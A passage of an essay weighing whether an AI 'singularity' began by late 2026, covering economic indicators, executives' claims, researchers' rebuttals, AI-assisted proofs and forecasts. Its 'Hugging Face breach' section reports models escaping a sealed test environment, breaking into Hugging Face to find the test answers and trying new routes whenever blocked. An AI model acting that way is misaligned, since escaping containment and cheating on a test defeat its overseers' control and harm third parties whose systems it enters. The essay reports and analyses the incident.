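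Delay and poor measurement could hide the start of an explosion, but not one that had reached Nordhaus's threshold. If output grew by 20% in a year but the accounts showed only 2%, they would have missed new goods and services worth 18% of the previous year's GDP, or more than $5 trillion in the United States. If this continued for another year, the gap would more than double.

The early years would be much harder to recognise. Suppose that growth starts at 2% a year and that this rate rises by 30% annually. After two years it would be 3.4%, which could also occur in an ordinary boom. It would pass 7% in the fifth year and 20% in the ninth. We can therefore use the national accounts to refute a claim that explosive growth has already reached the economy, but not to determine whether software feedback has begun inside an AI company.

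### What investors expect

Investment has risen much more than output. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises estimates that the five largest builders of data centres spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and will spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

This spending, like the army's early negotiations with DuPont, mainly reflects what the spenders expect, and it would look the same if they were wrong. Building a data centre also adds to GDP before its computers do any useful work, although imported chips do not count towards that increase.

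Interest rates are another sign of expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand a higher return. The Stanford tracker rated the evidence from real interest rates as neutral in its June edition and mild in its July edition. But government borrowing and central banks also affect interest rates, and rates can provide early evidence of rapid growth only if investors expect it.

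The tracker includes a more direct test of whether machines are close to reproducing themselves. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics pays for capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain. This share would be 100% if machines did all the work, from mining the materials to assembling the products. In July 2026 it was flat or slightly falling, so the boom in data centres had not yet made electronics production less dependent on labour.

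The economists whose estimates Windfall Trust summarises also calculated how much growth would justify AI companies' spending. In their model, the companies invest so much because they expect one or more sudden rises in productivity around 2029 and 2030, and average economic growth increases from 2% to 7%. Growth of 7% would transform the economy, doubling output in about ten years instead of 35, but it is only about a third of the rate Nordhaus chose as the mark of a singularity.

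## Had the singularity begun by late 2026?

The national accounts for 2026 looked fairly ordinary, but by then several heads of AI companies had said that the singularity was here or close. Most did not define the term, and the few who explained it meant different things.

### What the company heads claimed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the fullest explanation. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". His main reason was that researchers could now use AI to speed up AI research. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without human involvement. He also described two other self-reinforcing loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots. Altman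 expected the change to feel gradual, because people quickly get used to each new ability.

More claims followed in 2026. Shivam dates most of them in *AI singularity explained*. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* mentions a statement Elon Musk made in January, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* describes his latest, from November. One of the claims was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability at all kinds of mental work.

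| Date | Speaker | Claim | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The takeoff has started | A gradual process in which AI helps to improve AI |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | The singularity has begun | None |
| 23 March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI has effectively arrived | A claim about human-level AI only |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in the "foothills of the singularity" | Today's AI agents are a dress rehearsal |
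| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The moment he and his colleagues used to joke about at lunch |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | Superintelligence has arrived | None |

Altman made his July remark in "How to Start a Startup", a 70-minute interview that Morse (2026) published on the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined "singularity" as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but none of the Altman remarks it quoted included that definition.

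Huang said that AGI had arrived and, a few months later, dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The two views are compatible, because a machine could match people at most work without making AI research accelerate. Hassabis's "foothills" is the most cautious of the phrases. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

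### Does every point on the curve look critical?

These claims appeal partly because recent progress feels steep. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that this feeling is not evidence of a critical point. He said the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from anywhere on an exponential curve. Altman had made nearly the same observation in his essay, where he described progress as "one smooth curve".

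Seth is right that an exponential has no "knee" to show an observer where on the curve he is, because its growth rate is constant. The hyperbola x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T, has a rising growth rate, so it looks different from different points on the curve.

| Position | Growth over the past year | Growth over the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a 25% exponential | 25% | 25% |
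| Hyperbola, 8 years before T | 12.5% | 14% |
| Hyperbola, 4 years before T | 25% | 33% |
| Hyperbola, 2 years before T | 50% | 100% |

Four years before the singularity, an observer of hyperbolic growth would have seen annual growth of 17%, then 20%, then 25%. With accurate measurements, he could tell that the growth was not exponential.

AI ability seems to have started growing faster. Epoch AI's index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before it, and Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast after October 2025. Each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to the index, so a straight line on it represents exponential growth, and a steeper line represents a faster exponential. Seth's argument can't explain the change of slope, but it applies again afterward, because a faster exponential has no critical point either. Hyperbolic growth would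 require the rate to keep rising, and Epoch AI found that two straight lines predicted most of its measures better than a hyperbola did.

The pace of new releases, which some people cite instead, can increase with no change in the rate of progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73, and the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days, according to figures from Forbes that Shivam quotes. Releases could become seven times as frequent even if models gained a steady 15 index points a year. A model released after 444 days would be 18 points better than the last, and one released after 60 days would be about 2.5 points better.

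Seth also thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight. That is true of changes that count only if they last, but some feedback thresholds can be identified in advance. Fermi's group worked out where their reactor's threshold was before they reached it.

### The researchers' replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's podcast remark, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI was not yet doing a significant fraction, it could hardly be running the whole process. This is a good argument against an explosion without people, but a weaker one against a self-sustaining loop, which could begin while people still did much of the work if the returns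 to research were high enough.

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Spending more on chips can also bring rapid progress, so showing a singularity in Good's sense would require separating the progress caused by AI from that caused by spending.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never come back, but everything seems the same as before. (This holds for very large black holes. Near a small one, the difference in gravity between head and feet would kill the traveller before he reached the horizon.) If the horizon is a point of no return, Altman's claims that humanity had passed it and that progress was one smooth curve are compatible, though Marcus, another critic, called the essay self-contradictory. However, the smooth curve gives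 no reason to believe that there is a horizon.

A traveller who knew the black hole's mass and his distance from it could calculate when he would cross the horizon, even if he felt nothing. Bostrom relied on similar indirect evidence when he judged that AI showed only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Using one, he said, is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) raises the same objection, that AI cannot yet learn "on the run". But this may hold back AI research less than it holds back an office assistant, because companies train new models every few months and can use what earlier models produced, which is a slow substitute for learning on the job.

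Two professors at the same university, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, rejected the comparison behind most of these claims. They argued that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask when AI will overtake people in general, but one can still ask when it will overtake them at AI research, the task that matters for an intelligence explosion.

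### Marcus's list of definitions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the people making the claim had said what it meant, so he tried several definitions himself.

- If the singularity means an age of abundance, it plainly hasn't come.
- If it means technological growth beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. He thinks they don't because of greed.
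- If it means that people merge with machines through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects, that is also some way off.
- If it means that nobody can see into the future any more, he doubted that we had reached that point.
- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, AI would have to do everything that the best human experts can do, and more.

For the last definition, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten.

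He is right to check the definitions one at a time, and most of his answers are hard to dispute. He is less convincing when he cites companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and later rehired people, because none of the definitions requires companies to employ fewer people by a particular date. His count of two tasks dates from July, four months before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some people would now add scientific discovery to those two, but most of the ten tasks would still remain.

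Marcus doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment as the singularity. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", so the two are closer on this point than Marcus's title suggests. If there is such a moment, Marcus doesn't expect it this decade.

### The Hugging Face breach

According to Shivam, the only person Business Insider quoted agreeing with Altman was James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI. Barrat thought AI had already "slipped from our control", and his evidence was an incident OpenAI had disclosed four days before the podcast.

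OpenAI had been testing how well its models, with reduced safety restrictions, could find and exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped from their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over several days, with the models trying another route whenever it blocked one.

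Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who accepted that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity but said the other part would be AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models had been trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the escape on incompetence. He told Live Science that engineers routinely build test environments that prevent this sort of escape, and that he had helped design one for confidential health data.

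Poor isolation explains why the models could get out, but not how they found a flaw that nobody knew about or kept going for days. The breach is therefore good evidence of skill and weak control, but much weaker evidence of a singularity in Good's sense. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto argued that AI systems "do not want anything". Even if he is right, such systems could take part in an intelligence explosion, because people would ask them to design better models.

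### Other scientific claims of November 2026

Musk's November declaration came two days after the release of the Riemann proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes several other results from the same month, some of which had passed much more checking than others.

One was about the difficulty of calculation. For a square of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger squares have more terms, and for a 20-by-20 square each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found anything comparable for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method exists. Formally, his conjecture is that two classes he defined, VP and VNP, differ.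 VP contains the formulas that can be calculated with a reasonably short series of additions and multiplications, and VNP includes the permanent.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof of the conjecture. Claude wrote Anthropic's paper and acknowledged in it that only AI readers had compared the formal statements with the claims in ordinary language. The Riemann proof did not have this weakness. Zvi points out in *AI #196* that the new result leaves open the better-known question of whether P equals NP. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on such questions, reacted to the month's proofs with one expletive repeated four times.

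The physics results are less certain. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. The preprint proposes a quantum description of empty space with gravity in it. Chandrasekaran worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens (pieces of text).

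He claims that the theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies, along with the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and a smaller correction to it. A correct theory should pass these tests, but he knew the answers in advance, so passing them is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction. The theory contains no matter, so Astra had not found a theory of everything, a possibility raised in some headlines. Lean could check the mathematics but not whether the theory describes nature. By late November nobody had verified the theory, and physicists disagreed about it.

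Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a post by Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at the company. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, so that a computer can do the calculations. They have struggled for decades to do this for the full Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Craig supplied a strategy, and Astra worked out most of the proof. He called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Hard questions remain, including whether the theory behaves properly as the grid becomes finer.

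Both physicists have ties to OpenAI, which is a reason to wait for outside checks. But the mathematical results came from two rival companies, and a 16-year-old student solved some smaller problems with an AI system she ran from her laptop. So the ability to do new mathematics with AI was not limited to one company or one problem.

Progress in mathematics may make other fields seem to be moving faster than they are, because a computer can check a proof within hours. Inc. Russia noted that faster theoretical work leaves researchers with more results to verify and interpret, and that AI cannot shorten the time physical experiments take. VentureBeat concluded that people had not yet reached a "post-human Singularity" but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", without saying which threshold it meant.

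Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, went further. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he argued that AI is already intelligent enough to automate AI research, and mainly lacks context and practical knowledge, because the research is much less demanding intellectually than the Riemann hypothesis. This assumes that a system able to solve the harder problem can solve the easier one, which was Hofstadter's mistake about chess. Unlike a mathematician who starts with a precise question, an AI researcher has to decide which questions are worth the computing time.

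In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. Two people who worked on it for about a week closed 23%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models were still much worse at choosing goals.

Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December, American security agencies and eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, called for a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The agencies referred to recent advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity. Zvi thought AI was involved but was still waiting for the situation to become clearer.

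### New forecasts of AGI

Some forecasters came to expect AGI sooner during these months. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had long given a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI, the least demanding version, by 2028. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that figure and thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived, CNA reported. In late November he raised the figure to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

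That is a smaller change than the headlines implied. His odds went from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, so he treated the autumn's news as almost twice as likely in a world where minimal AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't.

Hassabis changed his forecast more. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and in May 2026 around 2030 or slightly sooner. He later shortened this to two or three years (2028 or 2029), moving the middle of his range from about 2033 to about 2029 in less than a year. He was at least responding to events, whereas many earlier forecasters kept AGI about twenty years away however much time passed. He still listed continual learning, better memory and more reliable reasoning as problems to solve.

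Larger groups of forecasters have predicted later dates. Live Science cites a 2025 study of more than 8,000 predictions, in which some forecasters gave human-level AI about a 50% chance within a few decades. Those predictions were all made before 2026. In July, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%, but a company can announce AGI before or after achieving it.

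Recent results favour the forecasters who expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd isn't neutral, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that he had underestimated progress too.

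If the same correction applied to Hassabis's estimate of two or three years, AGI would arrive between about 2028 and 2035. This applies Todd's rule far beyond the forecasts he scored, which covered a short period in which existing methods kept working. AGI may depend on abilities that nobody yet knows how to build.

### A verdict on each version

The versions of the singularity require different things, so they need separate verdicts.

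| Version | What it requires | Observed by early December 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | A growth rate that stays constant or rises | Faster gains in AI ability since 2024 | A starting date |
| Altman's gradual version | AI helps to improve AI | It does | A stated amount of help that counts as the start |
| Good | Machines that outdo the best human designers, with gains that don't shrink | AI leads some research while people supervise | Ability at every kind of mental work, and proof that the loop sustains itself |
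| Vinge | A mind greater than any human's, after which forecasting fails | Mathematical results that no person had achieved | Similar ability in other fields, and a failure of forecasting |
| Von Neumann | Human affairs cannot continue in their familiar form | Upheaval in mathematics and programming | Comparable change in most people's lives |
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines, by 2045 | Computing continues to improve | The merger |
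| Chalmers | AI as far above the best human as that person is above a mouse | Nothing close to this | A superintelligence that earlier AI designed |

The first two versions are true but uninformative. Change was accelerating long before anyone built an AI system, so acceleration is no reason to say that a singularity began in 2025. Altman's version has a similar problem because, as Crowcroft pointed out, people have always used tools to make better tools, and programmers have used software to write better software since the first compilers. The strength of the feedback would distinguish a takeoff, and Altman gave no figure for it. Some of his other statements are easier to check. He predicted in 2025 that systems able to produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that year's work in mathematics supports the prediction. He also said that robots able to do real-world tasks might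 arrive in 2027.

Good's intelligence explosion had probably not begun, but this is the least certain of the negative verdicts. In the main published estimate, averaged over models up to Claude Opus 4.8, the research loop had little more than half the strength needed for an explosion. Newer models may have strengthened it, and it could pass the threshold without a visible jump in progress. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would surpass people at everything, certainly did not exist. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk's November post that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not require driving, so this limitation doesn't rule one out.

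The case for Vinge's version is stronger than most critics allow, because he also counted people working so closely with computers that the combination was superhuman. A mathematician and Claude together solved a problem that had been open for 167 years. But that was one field, and Vinge's later standard covered every intellectual and creative dimension. The limit he expected on prediction had not arrived either. Forecasters made large errors, but mostly in the same direction, and a simple correction to the company leaders' dates would have worked fairly well. Altman's successful prediction about 2026 reflects well on his judgement, but it is also evidence that this version of the singularity had not begun.

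Altman expects nearly the opposite of the break in human affairs that Ulam attributed to von Neumann. He wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and that the decade might not be wildly different in the most important ways. If his description is right, whatever has begun is not von Neumann's singularity. Kurzweil's singularity was not due until 2045, so its absence in 2026 does not count against his forecast.

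Altman's "event horizon" also implies a point of no return, which none of the rows in the table tests. OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, so companies could still stop individual systems. There was no direct evidence about whether frontier development as a whole could still be stopped, because nobody had tried to halt it everywhere. More than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments in July to prepare ways to slow development if necessary. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Companies had shown that they could hold back individual products, though. Anthropic decided in April not to release its Mythos model and offered an equally powerful one to some customers about two months later, and Meta delayed its Muse model by months.
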